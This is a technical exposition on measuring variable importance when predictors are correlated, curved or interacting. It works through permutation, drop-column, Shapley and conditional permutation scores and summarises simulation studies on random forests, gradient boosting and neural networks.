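The unique part of a predictor's curve is the part that the other predictors cannot predict, even with a flexible model. In a linear model with jointly normal predictors, its variance is the squared coefficient times the variance of the predictor's own unique part.

### How much of a curved effect survives dropping

Suppose x1 and x2 are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Dropping x1 loses a fraction 1 − r² of the variance due to its linear effect, because x2 can account for the rest. At r = 0.9, this fraction is 0.19.

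For the parabola x1² − 1, x1 can be written as 0.9·x2 plus a unique part with variance 0.19. Given x2, the average of x1² − 1 is 0.81·x2² + 0.19 − 1, or 0.81·(x2² − 1). This shrunken parabola in x2 is the best replacement for the parabola in x1. It has 0.81² = 0.66 of the original variance, so dropping x1 removes the other 0.34.

The same calculation works for all the Hermite polynomials, a family that begins with x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. They are uncorrelated with one another when x is standard normal, and any effect with finite variance is a weighted sum of them. Up to a constant factor, the polynomial of degree k is the coefficient of tᵏ in the power series of exp(tx − t²/2).

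Given x2, x1 is normal with mean r·x2 and variance 1 − r². Averaging exp(t·x1 − t²/2) over this distribution gives exp(tr·x2 − (tr)²/2), which is the same expression with x2 in place of x1 and tr in place of t. Matching the powers of t shows that the best prediction of the degree-k polynomial in x1 is rᵏ times the same polynomial in x2. The prediction has a fraction r²ᵏ of the variance, so:

fraction of the effect's variance lost by dropping x1 = 1 − r²ᵏ

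| Effect of x1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (degree 1) | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| x1² − 1 (degree 2) | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| x1³ − 3x1 (degree 3) | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Collinearity reduces the measured importance of curved effects less than that of linear ones. At r = 0.9, x2 predicts x1 with a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations. An error of this size changes the predicted response little when the effect is linear, but more when the curve changes direction over a short distance.

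Most curves combine several degrees. For example, x1³ is the sum of the degree-3 polynomial and 3x1, which have variances of 6 and 9, so its fraction at r = 0.9 is (6 × 0.47 + 9 × 0.19)/15 = 0.30. At the same correlation, the fraction is 0.24 for an effect that is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, and 0.53 for the wave sin(2·x1).

These differences can change a ranking. Consider two predictors with a correlation of 0.9 and this response:

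y = x1 + (x2² − 1)/√2 + noise

Both effects have variance 1, so both predictors have a permutation importance of 2. Both have a VIF of 5.3, but the drop-column importance is 0.19 for x1 and 0.34 for x2. Under the linear rule, drop-column importance equals permutation importance divided by twice the VIF. This gives 0.19 for both predictors, which is correct only for x1.

The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the refitted model can fit a curve in x1. Suppose instead that the analyst's formula allows only a straight line in x1 and a parabola in x2. When x2 is dropped, a straight line in x1 cannot replace any of the parabola, so the drop-column importance of x2 is 1, over five times that of x1. Part of this score comes from restricting x1 to a straight line rather than from information that only x2 carries.

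The discount also depends on how the predictors are related. In the stand-in example, x2 can replace at least half of the effect of x1 even though their correlation is zero, which would suggest no discount. The fractions in the table hold only for jointly normal predictors.

Shapley shares change in the same way, because x2 gets credit for what it can predict alone. If y depends only on x1, x2's share of the explained variance is r²/2 when the effect is linear and r⁴/2 when it is quadratic. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in their quadratic design, which give x2 population shares of 0.4%, 6.5% and 33%. With a linear effect, the shares would be 4.5%, 18% and 41%.

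### Counting interactions

Two predictors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The simplest case is y = x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1, so y also has variance 1.

Suppose y = x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Shuffling x1 replaces it with an independent draw, and the average squared difference between the old and new products is 2. Each predictor therefore has a permutation importance of 2, twice the total variance of y. Without x1, the best prediction is zero whatever the value of x2, so dropping either predictor leaves all the variance unexplained. Neither predictor explains any variance alone, but together they explain all of it, so each gets a Shapley share of 0.5. A linear fit gives both a coefficient of zero.

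Adding an independent predictor x3 with a coefficient of 1 shows what this does to rankings. For y = x1·x2 + x3, the scores are:

| Population value | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, linear model | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permutation importance, correct model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drop-column importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The predictors tie under permutation and drop-column importance, but x3 ranks first under the Shapley share. The first two measures count the interaction twice, once for each predictor in it, because permuting or dropping either one removes the whole interaction. They would count a product of three predictors three times, while the Shapley share would give each predictor a third. Double counting is appropriate for estimating how much predictive accuracy would be lost if a sensor failed, but it inflates the total when the scores are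 added up.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* gives an example using real data on hourly bike rentals in Washington. A neural network with an R-squared of about 0.93 predicted the logarithm of rentals from ten predictors, including whether the day was a working day. Rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours on working days but not on other days. Averaged over the hours, the effect of a working day is small, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Including interactions raises the paper's importance measure for this predictor to 0.56, the second-largest of the ten.

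Permutation importance also ranks the working day second, behind the hour. A Shapley score, which splits the interaction between the two predictors, ranks it fourth. The correlations between working day, weekday and holiday may account for some of the difference, but the formulas predict a difference in this direction. The paper recommends comparing a predictor's importance with and without interactions, since a large gap shows that the predictor affects the response mainly through interactions with other predictors.

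### Interactions between correlated predictors

Correlation changes these results. If x1 and x2 are jointly normal with correlation c, the variance of x1·x2 is 1 + c², and each predictor's permutation importance is still twice this variance. But each predictor alone now explains a variance of 2c², because when x1 is close to x2, their product is close to x2².

| Correlation between x1 and x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
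|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of x1·x2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| Permutation importance of each | 2 | 2.5 | 3.62 |
| Variance that each explains alone | 0 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| Drop-column importance of each | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Permutation importance in a linear model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, dropping one leaves only 10% of the variance of their product unexplained, compared with 19% for a straight-line effect of the dropped predictor and 34% for a parabola. Collinearity therefore reduces the apparent importance of an interaction between the two predictors more than that of either kind of separate effect. It also makes the interaction hard to distinguish from a curve in one predictor, because a parabola in either predictor alone would explain 90% of the product's variance, while a linear model would explain none of it.

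A linear model can detect a product of three predictors when the predictors are correlated. For y = x1·x2·x3, Boon reports an average slope of 0.5 for each predictor when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The slope for x1 is the average of x2·x3, which is the correlation between x2 and x3. If the predictors were independent, all three slopes would be zero.

A null predictor can also share the credit for an interaction. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen consider y = z·w + noise, where z and w are independent and a third predictor, q, is correlated with z but absent from the equation. None of the three explains any variance alone. The drop-column scores are 1 − c² for z, 1 for w and 0 for q, where c is the correlation between z and q.

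The Shapley share of q is positive because q helps to predict the product when w is available and z is not. Averaged over the six orders of entry, its share is c²/6. With a correlation of 0.9, the shares are 0.23 for z, 0.64 for w and 0.14 for q. Although z and w play identical parts in the equation, w gets almost three times as much credit as z because no other predictor can replace it. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen stress that the credit for q is not an error, since the Shapley share is supposed to divide shared information.

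### Simulations with curvature and correlation

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also ran one of the few simulations that vary curvature and correlation together. They crossed four kinds of response with correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, sample sizes of 200 and 1,000, and 10 or 50 predictors, and ran each of the 48 combinations 50 times. One kind of response combined parabolas, sine waves, absolute values and straight lines, and another used only products of pairs of predictors. They compared gradient boosting with elastic net, a penalised linear regression, and with two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained neural networks that read the training data as input and need no tuning.

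Elastic net predicted best when the response was linear. On the curved responses, only 52% of the predictors with its highest drop-column scores were in the equation. On the interactions, 37% were, only slightly better than the 35% or so expected from picking predictors at random, while the flexible models got 79% to 83% right. Elastic net's partial success on the curved responses makes sense, since a straight line explains about 15% of the variance of a wave like sin(2x) but none of the variance of a centred parabola.

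Strong correlation still made some of the flexible models worse at identifying the predictors in the equation. With interactions, 1,000 observations, 50 predictors and a correlation of 0.9, the two foundation models identified 67% and 57% of them, compared with an average of 75% for gradient boosting.

Flexible models can also assign marginal importance to predictors that have none. In the interaction design, no predictor explains any variance alone. When Yasenov and Adams-Cohen fitted gradient boosting to one predictor at a time, the absolute scores totaled between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the response. The foundation models' totals were 0.07 and 0.32. Some of the difference may come from reusing the full model's settings, which encourages boosted models to overfit when only one predictor remains.

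Even models that predict equally well can rank curved effects differently. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* describes a simulation with 10,000 observations in which the response is the sum of a straight line in x1, a parabola in x2, an S-shaped curve in x3 and an interaction between x1 and x2. Each of the four terms has a variance of 4/3. The correlation between x2 and x3 is 0.9, and x4 has no effect. The formulas for the correct model give x1 and x2 a permutation importance of 2 × (4/3 + 4/3) = 5.33 and x3 one of 2.67. The table shows square roots, as the paper does:

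| Square root of permutation importance | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |

All three fitted models have an R-squared of about 0.97, close to the best possible. The neural network's scores match the formulas, but the random forest ranks x3 above x2. According to the paper, this happens because the tree-based models predict poorly for the unfamiliar combinations of x2 and x3 that shuffling creates. The score of x1, which is independent of x2 and only weakly correlated with x3, is almost the same in all three models.

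Bladen and Cutler extended their simulations with four correlated predictors to nonlinear responses. The squared and cosine designs kept the predictors' correlations and coefficients from the linear simulation, while the interaction design used a new set of independent predictors:

- In the squared design, they rescaled each predictor to be uniform between −1 and 1, squared it, and added a little noise.
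- In the cosine design, each predictor was uniform over four full waves of a cosine, and there was no noise.
- In the interaction design, eight independent normal predictors formed four products with coefficients 4, 2, 1 and 0.

A linear regression would be useless in all three designs. Its population coefficients are all zero because the distribution of the predictors is symmetric and reversing the sign of every predictor leaves the response unchanged. Bladen and Cutler used random forests, again with separate training and validation data. They averaged results over 20 repetitions and varied the number of predictors the trees could choose from at each split.

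In the squared and cosine designs, correlated predictors with a coefficient of 5 scored differently from independent predictors with the same coefficient. The additive formula gives the two groups equal permutation importance, so the gap comes from the fitted forests, not the population values. The gap was largest for the forest's built-in score, which tests each tree separately, and smaller when Bladen and Cutler shuffled the validation data and used the whole forest's predictions. Scores generally became closer to proportional to the coefficients as the trees had more predictors to choose from at each split.

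When Bladen and Cutler shuffled the training data, null predictors scored well above zero in every design, with by far the largest inflation in the cosine design. The cosine response contains no noise, so the forests cannot have been fitting random errors. More likely, the effects of the other predictors acted as noise when a tree split on a null predictor, and the forest fitted chance patterns in them. Most of the inflation disappeared on validation data, though a slight bias remained in the cosine design. Because of this inflation, Bladen and Cutler advise using held-out data, and suggest cross-validation when there are too few observations to set any aside.

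## Random forests, boosting and neural networks with correlated predictors

In a least-squares model, a predictor's permutation importance depends only on its coefficient and variance, but no rule this simple holds for flexible models. Shuffling one of two correlated predictors creates combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the score then depends on what the model predicts for them. Correlation also affects how the training algorithm builds the model, so a predictor can have very different scores in two models with similar accuracy.

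### Predictions where there are no data

Extrapolation means predicting for inputs unlike any in the training data. Suppose x1 and x2 are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The gap x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the real data and 1.41 after a shuffle. About a third of the shuffled observations have a larger gap than 99.7% of the real ones.

Even a linear regression can extrapolate badly if it contains products of predictors. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one with all pairwise products to 506 house values from Boston, and its R-squared on test data was about 0.92. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots increased the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. The increase was only 0.72 when they restricted the shuffle to keep the predictor values plausible. Restricting the shuffle lowers the importance score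 of any correlated predictor, even in a model that extrapolates well, but a 300-fold drop is hard to explain that way. The scores of a random forest changed much less, probably because its predictions are averages of training responses and so cannot fall outside their range.

A forest can still be wrong within that range. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, simulated a response equal to x1 plus a little noise. A second predictor, x2, had no effect on the response but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Both predictors were uniform between 0 and 1, so the data lay near the diagonal of a square. They trained a forest on 200 observations and repeated this 100 times.

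Each tree divides the square into rectangular leaves and predicts the average training response in each leaf. The corner where x1 is 0.9 and x2 is 0.1 contains almost no data, so the leaf that covers it must extend to areas with more observations. In some trees, the leaf includes observations where both predictors are high, and the tree correctly predicts about 0.9. In others, it includes observations where both are low, and the tree predicts about 0.1. If half the trees make each prediction, the forest predicts about 0.5.

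Changing x2 from 0.9 to 0.1 while x1 stays at 0.9 therefore lowers the prediction by 0.4, although x2 has no effect on the response. Changing x1 from 0.9 to 0.1 while x2 stays at 0.9 should lower the prediction by 0.8 but lowers it by only 0.4. Extrapolation here understates the importance of x1 and overstates that of x2.

Neural networks extrapolate differently. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks on the same kind of data and found that the networks' predictions varied more at points farther from the data. This variation raises importance scores on average, because squared error penalises predictions that are too high and too low alike.

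### Ten predictors with known coefficients

The main simulation of Hooker and colleagues is the one with ten predictors and 2,000 observations that Hooker and Mentch had already used to compare linear and flexible models. Every predictor is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Only x1 and x2 are correlated. Since each predictor has a variance of 1/12, the correct permutation importance is the squared coefficient divided by 6, whatever the correlation:

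| | x1 to x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 | x9 | x10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Permutation importance | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Unlike the linear models, the forests and neural networks ranked the predictors incorrectly when the correlation was 0.9. They placed x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one.

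Hooker and colleagues then lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. Counting up from the least important predictor, x1 and x2 should now have an average rank of 4, because they share ranks 3, 4 and 5 with x8. (The paper's text gives the correct value as 5, but a figure caption has 4.)

In small samples, even a weak correlation made the pair look more important than x3, x4 and x5. With more data, this error disappeared for weak correlations. For strong ones, the average rank moved towards the correct value but never fell below 5, even with 5,000 observations.

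Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the original simulation with different software and confirmed the result only for forests. At a correlation of 0.9, their neural networks gave x1 and x2 about the same scores as when the predictors were independent. The networks' mean squared error was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so they had learned the equation almost perfectly. The forests' error was 0.12. Scores are therefore not always inflated in neural networks, and a network that fits a simple relationship very well may also extrapolate well.

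Extrapolation alone cannot explain why forests inflate both scores. Suppose the response is x1 + x2. At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, where there are no data, the correct prediction is 1. Leaves that extend there from data near (0.9, 0.9) predict about 1.8, and leaves that extend there from data near (0.1, 0.1) predict about 0.2, so the forest's average is close to correct. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the inflation also depends on how many splits the trees make on the correlated pair.

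### Greedy splitting

A tree-building algorithm is greedy, which means that at each step it makes the single split that reduces the error most, without considering later splits. Least squares estimates all the coefficients jointly. Bladen and colleagues explain the consequence with a response to which two highly correlated and two independent predictors contribute equally:

y = 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + 2x4 + noise

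Because x1 and x2 are nearly the same, either can replace both, with a coefficient of almost 4. If their correlation is 0.9 and every predictor has variance 1, the covariance with the response is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 for x1 and 2 for x3. For normal variables, a split at the median reduces the mean squared error by 0.64 times the squared covariance. This reduction is 9.2 for x1 and 2.5 for x3, so the first split is on x1 or x2.

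The effect reverses if x2 has a coefficient of −2. The covariance of x1 with the response is then 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and a split on x1 removes only 0.03. The algorithm will split on x3 and x4 many times before it splits on x1 or x2, although all four coefficients are the same size. Greedy splitting overstates the importance of a pair of predictors whose effects reinforce each other and understates it when their effects cancel. Effects also cancel when both coefficients are positive and the predictors are negatively correlated.

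Later splits could correct the imbalance if data were unlimited, but each split divides the observations. A tree that starts with 2,000 observations and stops at about five per leaf makes only eight or nine splits along a typical path, which is less than one per predictor when there are ten predictors. The forest approximates the effects of predictors it splits on late more crudely, which lowers their permutation importance. A correlated pair can therefore rise in the ranking partly because the forest underestimates the importance of the independent predictors.

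Forests limit greediness by considering only a random subset of the predictors at each split. This makes splits on weaker predictors more likely, but it can do the same for null predictors. In the three-predictor example, suppose the algorithm considers two predictors at a time. With enough data, the first split is on x1 whenever x1 is available, which is two thirds of the time. Otherwise it is on x2, because x2 explains 3.24 units of variance by itself and x3 explains only 1. The first split is never on x3, even though x3 has an effect of its own and x2 has none.

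### Single trees and whole forests

The score built into most random forest software has a further source of inflation. For each tree, the software shuffles a predictor among the out-of-bag observations, the roughly 37% that the tree was not trained on, and then averages the increase in error across trees. An alternative is to shuffle the predictor in held-out data and measure the increase in error of the forest's averaged prediction. Both methods avoid testing a tree on its own training data, but they can disagree when predictors are correlated.

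An extreme case shows the reason. Take the equation with four coefficients of 2 and suppose that half of the trees use x1 and ignore x2, while the other half do the opposite. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each tree as a linear model. A tree that ignores x2 gives x1 a coefficient of 3.8. The covariance formula for permutation importance then gives:

| Permutation importance | x1 | x2 | x3 |
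|---|---|---|---|
| Trees that ignore x2 | 28.9 | 0 | 8 |
| Trees that ignore x1 | 0 | 28.9 | 8 |
| Average of the single-tree scores | 14.4 | 14.4 | 8 |
| Score of the whole forest | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8 |

Averaging the trees' predictions halves the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 1.9. Since importance depends on the square of the coefficient, averaging the scores of separate trees gives a much larger number than scoring the averaged prediction. The scores from the averaged prediction are close to the correct value of 8, while the single-tree scores for x1 and x2 are well above those for x3.

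The choice of method can also change the rank of a null predictor. If half of the trees in the three-predictor example used x2 in place of x1, x2 would score 3.24 by the single-tree method and 1.62 by the whole-forest method. x3 scores 2 by both methods, so only the single-tree method would rank x2 above x3.

Real trees usually split on both members of a correlated pair, so the gap is smaller in practice, but it goes in the same direction in simulations. Bladen and Cutler found the largest differences between correlated and independent predictors in the built-in score, and Hooker and colleagues found that weak correlations in small samples distorted out-of-bag scores the most. When predictors are correlated, shuffling held-out data and scoring the whole forest is the better default, because the whole forest makes the predictions.

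### First-mover bias in boosting

In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the previous ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the method gives a lasting advantage to whichever of several correlated predictors it happens to split on first, which they call first-mover bias. They measure importance by average absolute SHAP values rather than permutation importance. SHAP values use the Shapley average to divide each prediction among the predictors.

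They simulated 5,000 observations of 50 predictors in ten groups of five. The response was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, so all five members of a group had the same effect. They then compared four procedures, all using the boosting library XGBoost:

- Train 30 models with different settings and explain the best one, which is common practice.
- Explain a single large model with about 15,000 trees.
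- Train 30 models that differ only in their random seed and average their SHAP values.
- Train 200 models with varied settings, keep a diverse selection of the accurate ones (typically about 12), and average their SHAP values. Caraker and colleagues call this method DASH.

They repeated everything on 50 new datasets for each correlation and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance scores from different repetitions:

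| Correlation within groups | Best of 30 | Large model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

Averaging independent models kept the rankings stable at every correlation, and changing the seed worked as well as the more elaborate method. The differences are small here, partly because the groups' effects differ so much that most of the ranking is easy.

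They are much larger on the breast tumour data with 30 measurements, where 21 pairs have correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the seeds. Stability was 0.376 for the best of 30 models, 0.862 for the average over seeds and 0.925 for DASH. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 did not improve stability, which was 0.339. A random forest, whose trees are already independent of one another, reached 0.922.

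This is good evidence that a single boosted model's ranking can depend heavily on chance, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The large model's instability may come partly from a poor fit, since it also predicted worse than the others, with a typical error of 0.73 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the best of 30. Its stability was also higher at a correlation of 0.5 than at 0, although Caraker and colleagues describe it as falling steadily with correlation.

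A more direct test measured how much of a group's total importance went to its top predictor. This share grew with the number of trees in a single model, but stayed flat in an average of independent models with the same total number of trees.

They explain this growth by saying that partly fitting the first predictor leaves errors that favour the same predictor again. A simple calculation suggests the opposite for the early trees. If predictors A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and a tree captures part of A's effect, the covariance of the remaining errors with B falls by only 0.9 times as much as their covariance with A, so the next tree should slightly favour B. A's advantage more likely comes later. Trees approximate a slope with steps, which leaves errors that are a jagged function of A. B is a poor substitute for A when a function changes direction over short distances, so later trees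 must split on A to correct these errors.

At a correlation of 0.95, rankings were much less stable with curved effects and interactions than in the linear simulation, even after averaging. Stability was 0.801 for the best of 30, 0.859 for the average over seeds and 0.884 for DASH. A stable ranking can also be wrong. Averaging tends to spread credit evenly within a group, which is right in the linear simulation only because every member has the same effect. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy measure assumes this even split and that their SHAP values still rely on predictions for implausible combinations of predictors.

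The averaged scores also accurately describe only the averaged model, not a single boosted model, because SHAP values add up across models and their average is exactly the SHAP value of the averaged prediction. For an organisation that uses a single boosted model, retraining with several seeds is still a useful check because it shows which parts of the ranking depend on the seed.

### A proposed correction for forest scores

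Hooker and colleagues find that forests score correlated predictors too high. In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead start from the premise that correlated predictors mask one another and score too low.

Both can happen. In the simulation by Hooker and colleagues, each correlated predictor has its own fixed effect, and the two effects reinforce each other. Zhou and colleagues consider several predictors that carry the same information, so the forest divides one effect among them. The same difference between fixed coefficients and fixed covariances made the results of Gregorutti and colleagues seem to contradict the linear formula.

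To score a predictor, Zhou and colleagues find the other predictors that correlate with it among observations with the same response. They remove these, train one forest with the predictor and another without it, and report the difference in accuracy. A second version sorts the predictors into separate clusters and removes the other predictors in the scored predictor's cluster.

Seven measurements of 210 wheat kernels from three varieties illustrate the correction. In the original forest, compactness, which is a function of area and perimeter, had almost no importance. The first version of the correction raised the importance of compactness slightly and that of area, perimeter and the length of the kernel's groove substantially. The clustering version left the importance of groove length unchanged, because it put groove length in a different cluster from area and perimeter even though they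 are correlated with it. The result can depend heavily on how the analyst forms the groups.

More seriously, the correction changes what the score measures. In the three-predictor example, with squared error instead of classification accuracy, x1 scores 4 when x2 is removed first, x2 scores 3.24 when x1 is removed first, and x3 scores 1. These scores equal the marginal associations. The method therefore gives high importance to a null predictor whenever it correlates with a useful one. That is reasonable for finding predictors that carry information about the response, but it does not correct an error in permutation importance.

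The evidence for the correction is also weak. Zhou and colleagues tested it on real datasets, where nobody knows the correct scores, and judged the results by whether they seemed plausible. For example, they considered near-zero scores for age and gender in a heart disease dataset clearly unreasonable because both matter medically. But a medically relevant predictor can add little to a forest that already has a patient's maximum heart rate, chest pain type and scan results.

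Their reason for removing predictors instead of shuffling them is also flawed. They argue that removing and shuffling are equivalent for a single predictor because trees rarely split on a shuffled column. That reason holds only if the forest is retrained after the shuffle, but permutation importance keeps the original forest.

### What the model does and what the data support

Dorador defends permutation importance on the grounds that it describes one particular fitted model, and this defence applies equally to a forest that extrapolates. Hooker and colleagues accept it for what they call a model audit, which aims only to summarise how a given model behaves. Their criticism applies when analysts use the scores to estimate the true relationship.

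The reply is convincing when the implausible combinations could occur, as with a broken sensor, because the user would then get the forest's extrapolated predictions.

Permutation importance is much less helpful when shuffling creates combinations of predictor values that never occur in use. The score then averages in predictions that nobody will request, in a region where the training data did little to determine the model's behaviour. The Boston regression was accurate on real houses, so we learn almost nothing from a score of 220 about how it makes its useful predictions. Conditional permutation importance avoids most of these unrealistic cases by keeping the shuffled values plausible. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl) describes it as a more partial measure of importance.

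Correlation between predictors can also cause problems when analysts use importance scores to choose predictors. Hooker and colleagues describe a common procedure that repeatedly removes the lowest-ranked predictor and trains a new forest. If the scores of a correlated pair are inflated, the procedure may keep both and discard a stronger independent predictor.

They found a possible case in data on hourly bike rentals. Temperature ranked high by the forest's out-of-bag score but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest, probably because the data also include a closely related "feels-like" temperature. An analyst who selected predictors by the out-of-bag score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though retraining showed that the year was harder to replace.

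## Measures designed for correlated predictors

Conditional permutation importance, which keeps the shuffled values plausible, lowers the score of any predictor that the others can replace. Other measures are designed to remove the effect of correlation, so that the score of x1 in the three-predictor example reflects its full coefficient of 2. Both approaches give the null predictor x2 a population score of zero, but they can rank x1 and x3 in opposite orders.

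### Shuffling within cells

Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional permutation importance for random forests in 2008. For each predictor, their method selects the other predictors that correlate with it. It divides the data into cells at the points where a tree splits on those correlated predictors, then shuffles the original predictor only within each cell. Each observation therefore receives the x1 of an observation with a similar x2.

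The score depends on how fine the cells are. For a correct linear model, it is twice the squared coefficient times the predictor's average variance within a cell. If the cells for x1 divide x2 into equally full ranges, the three-predictor example gives:

| Number of cells | 1 | 2 | 4 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x1 | 8 | 3.87 | 2.42 | 1.52 |

Shuffling within a single cell gives ordinary permutation importance. Small cells need a lot of data, because splitting each of ten correlated predictors once can create 1,024 cells. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* notes that the cells must then be large to contain enough observations, so shuffling may still force the model to extrapolate.

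Debeer and Strobl revised the method in 2020. A threshold determines which predictors are related closely enough to help form the cells, and they treat it as a setting that makes the score more marginal or more partial. Their version was much faster and gave more stable scores in simulations.

### Shuffling residuals

A later method works with any model and needs no cells. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, describe it as follows:

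1. Train the main model on one part of the data and keep the rest for testing.
2. On the test data, predict x_j from the other predictors with a random forest and compute the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predicted values of x_j.
4. Give the main model the rebuilt x_j with the other predictors unchanged, and record how much the error rises for each observation.
5. Repeat the shuffle, average the rises, and divide the average by its estimated standard deviation to get a test statistic.

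In the three-predictor example, each observation keeps the part of x1 that x2 predicts and receives another observation's residual, the part that x2 does not predict. The method assumes that the residuals have the same spread whatever the values of the other predictors. If they don't, an analyst can instead draw new values from the observations that fall in the same leaf of the forest.

### False positives and power

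Chamma and colleagues tested how often the method wrongly flags null predictors. They simulated 300 observations of 100 predictors in ten blocks, with a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 within each block. The response depended on one predictor from each of five blocks, through linear, logarithmic and product terms. They ran each setting 100 times with a neural network as the main model and a target false-positive rate of 5%.

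Conditional permutation flagged null predictors at the 5% target rate at every correlation, while ordinary permutation flagged more of them as the correlation rose. The two methods ranked useful predictors above null ones about equally well and had similar power (the share of useful predictors that a test detects). At the strongest correlation, ordinary permutation detected somewhat more useful predictors, as expected of a test that flags too many predictors.

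The next simulation used 50 predictors with a correlation of 0.8 within blocks, 100 to 1,000 observations, and five kinds of response, including a binary response and one built only from products of predictors. Only conditional permutation kept its false-positive rate to 5% for all five. In a separate simulation, raising the sample size to 10,000 did not fix this problem for ordinary permutation.

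They then compared more methods with 1,000 observations:

| Method | False positives near 5% in every setting | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation, neural network | Yes | High |
| Conditional permutation, random forest | Yes | Low |
| Drop-column importance, random forest | Yes | Low |
| Ordinary permutation, neural network | No | High |
| Shuffling within cells, random forest | No | High |

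The low power of drop-column importance here is probably due to the forest, since conditional permutation also lost power with a forest. When Chamma and colleagues refitted a neural network instead, drop-column importance ranked the predictors well and controlled false positives, but took far longer to compute. Coarse cells could explain the cell method's false positives, although the simulation does not isolate the cause.

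They also analysed data on 8,357 volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large medical study. In a model that predicted age, ordinary permutation flagged 66 brain measurements and conditional permutation rejected 16 of those. Nobody knows which of the 66 are truly redundant. Most of the predictors correlate weakly, and both methods controlled false positives when the response was simulated from them, so the choice of method matters less for data like these.

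### Twice the drop-column score

Unlike conditional permutation importance, drop-column importance refits the model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the two still measure the same quantity under squared error when the model is the true regression function, which gives the average response for any values of the predictors.

Fix the values of all the other predictors. The original x_j and its replacement are then two independent draws from the same distribution, so the average squared difference between their predictions is twice the variance of the prediction. The noise cancels, which makes this the whole rise in error. Without x_j, the best a refitted model can do is predict the average over that distribution, and its error rises by the variance once. Averaging over the other predictors gives:

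conditional permutation importance = 2 × drop-column importance

In a linear model, this is 2b_j²·Var(u_j), where u_j is the unique part of x_j.

| Population value | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 1.52 | 0 | 2 |
| Drop-column importance | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |

Sensitivity analysts, who study how the inputs of computer simulations affect the output, call the drop-column quantity the total Sobol index. Reyero Lobo and colleagues define it as the average variance of the response given the other predictors, but that definition would include the noise and give x2 a score of 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman state the correct version, which replaces the response with the true regression function.

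The factor of 2 comes from using a single random replacement. If an analyst averages the model's predictions over K replacements before computing the error, the error rises by (1 + 1/K) times the drop-column score. With 100 replacements, x1 scores 0.77, compared with 0.76 from refitting.

The two scores therefore rank predictors identically in the population. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use this to criticise textbooks that call the methods incomparable because one describes a model and the other a training procedure. They are right about the population values, but the two scores can differ for a particular fitted model.

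### Why the estimates still differ

If a linear model estimates the true coefficient b_j as b̂_j, the conditional score of x_j on new data is 2·b̂_j·b_j·Var(u_j). The earlier ridge regression had coefficients of 1.45 for x1 and 0.45 for x2, so half the conditional score of x1 is 0.55 instead of 0.76. The conditional score of x2 is exactly zero because its true coefficient is zero, although the model uses x2 and ordinary permutation gives it a score of 0.45.

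The importance of x2 is zero whether or not the model is linear. If a predictor adds nothing once the others are known, a plausible replacement is interchangeable with the original, so swapping them cannot change the expected error of any fixed model. Ewald and colleagues therefore state this result without any condition on the model. Ordinary permutation can change the expected error even when the predictor adds nothing, which explains most of the difference in false positives.

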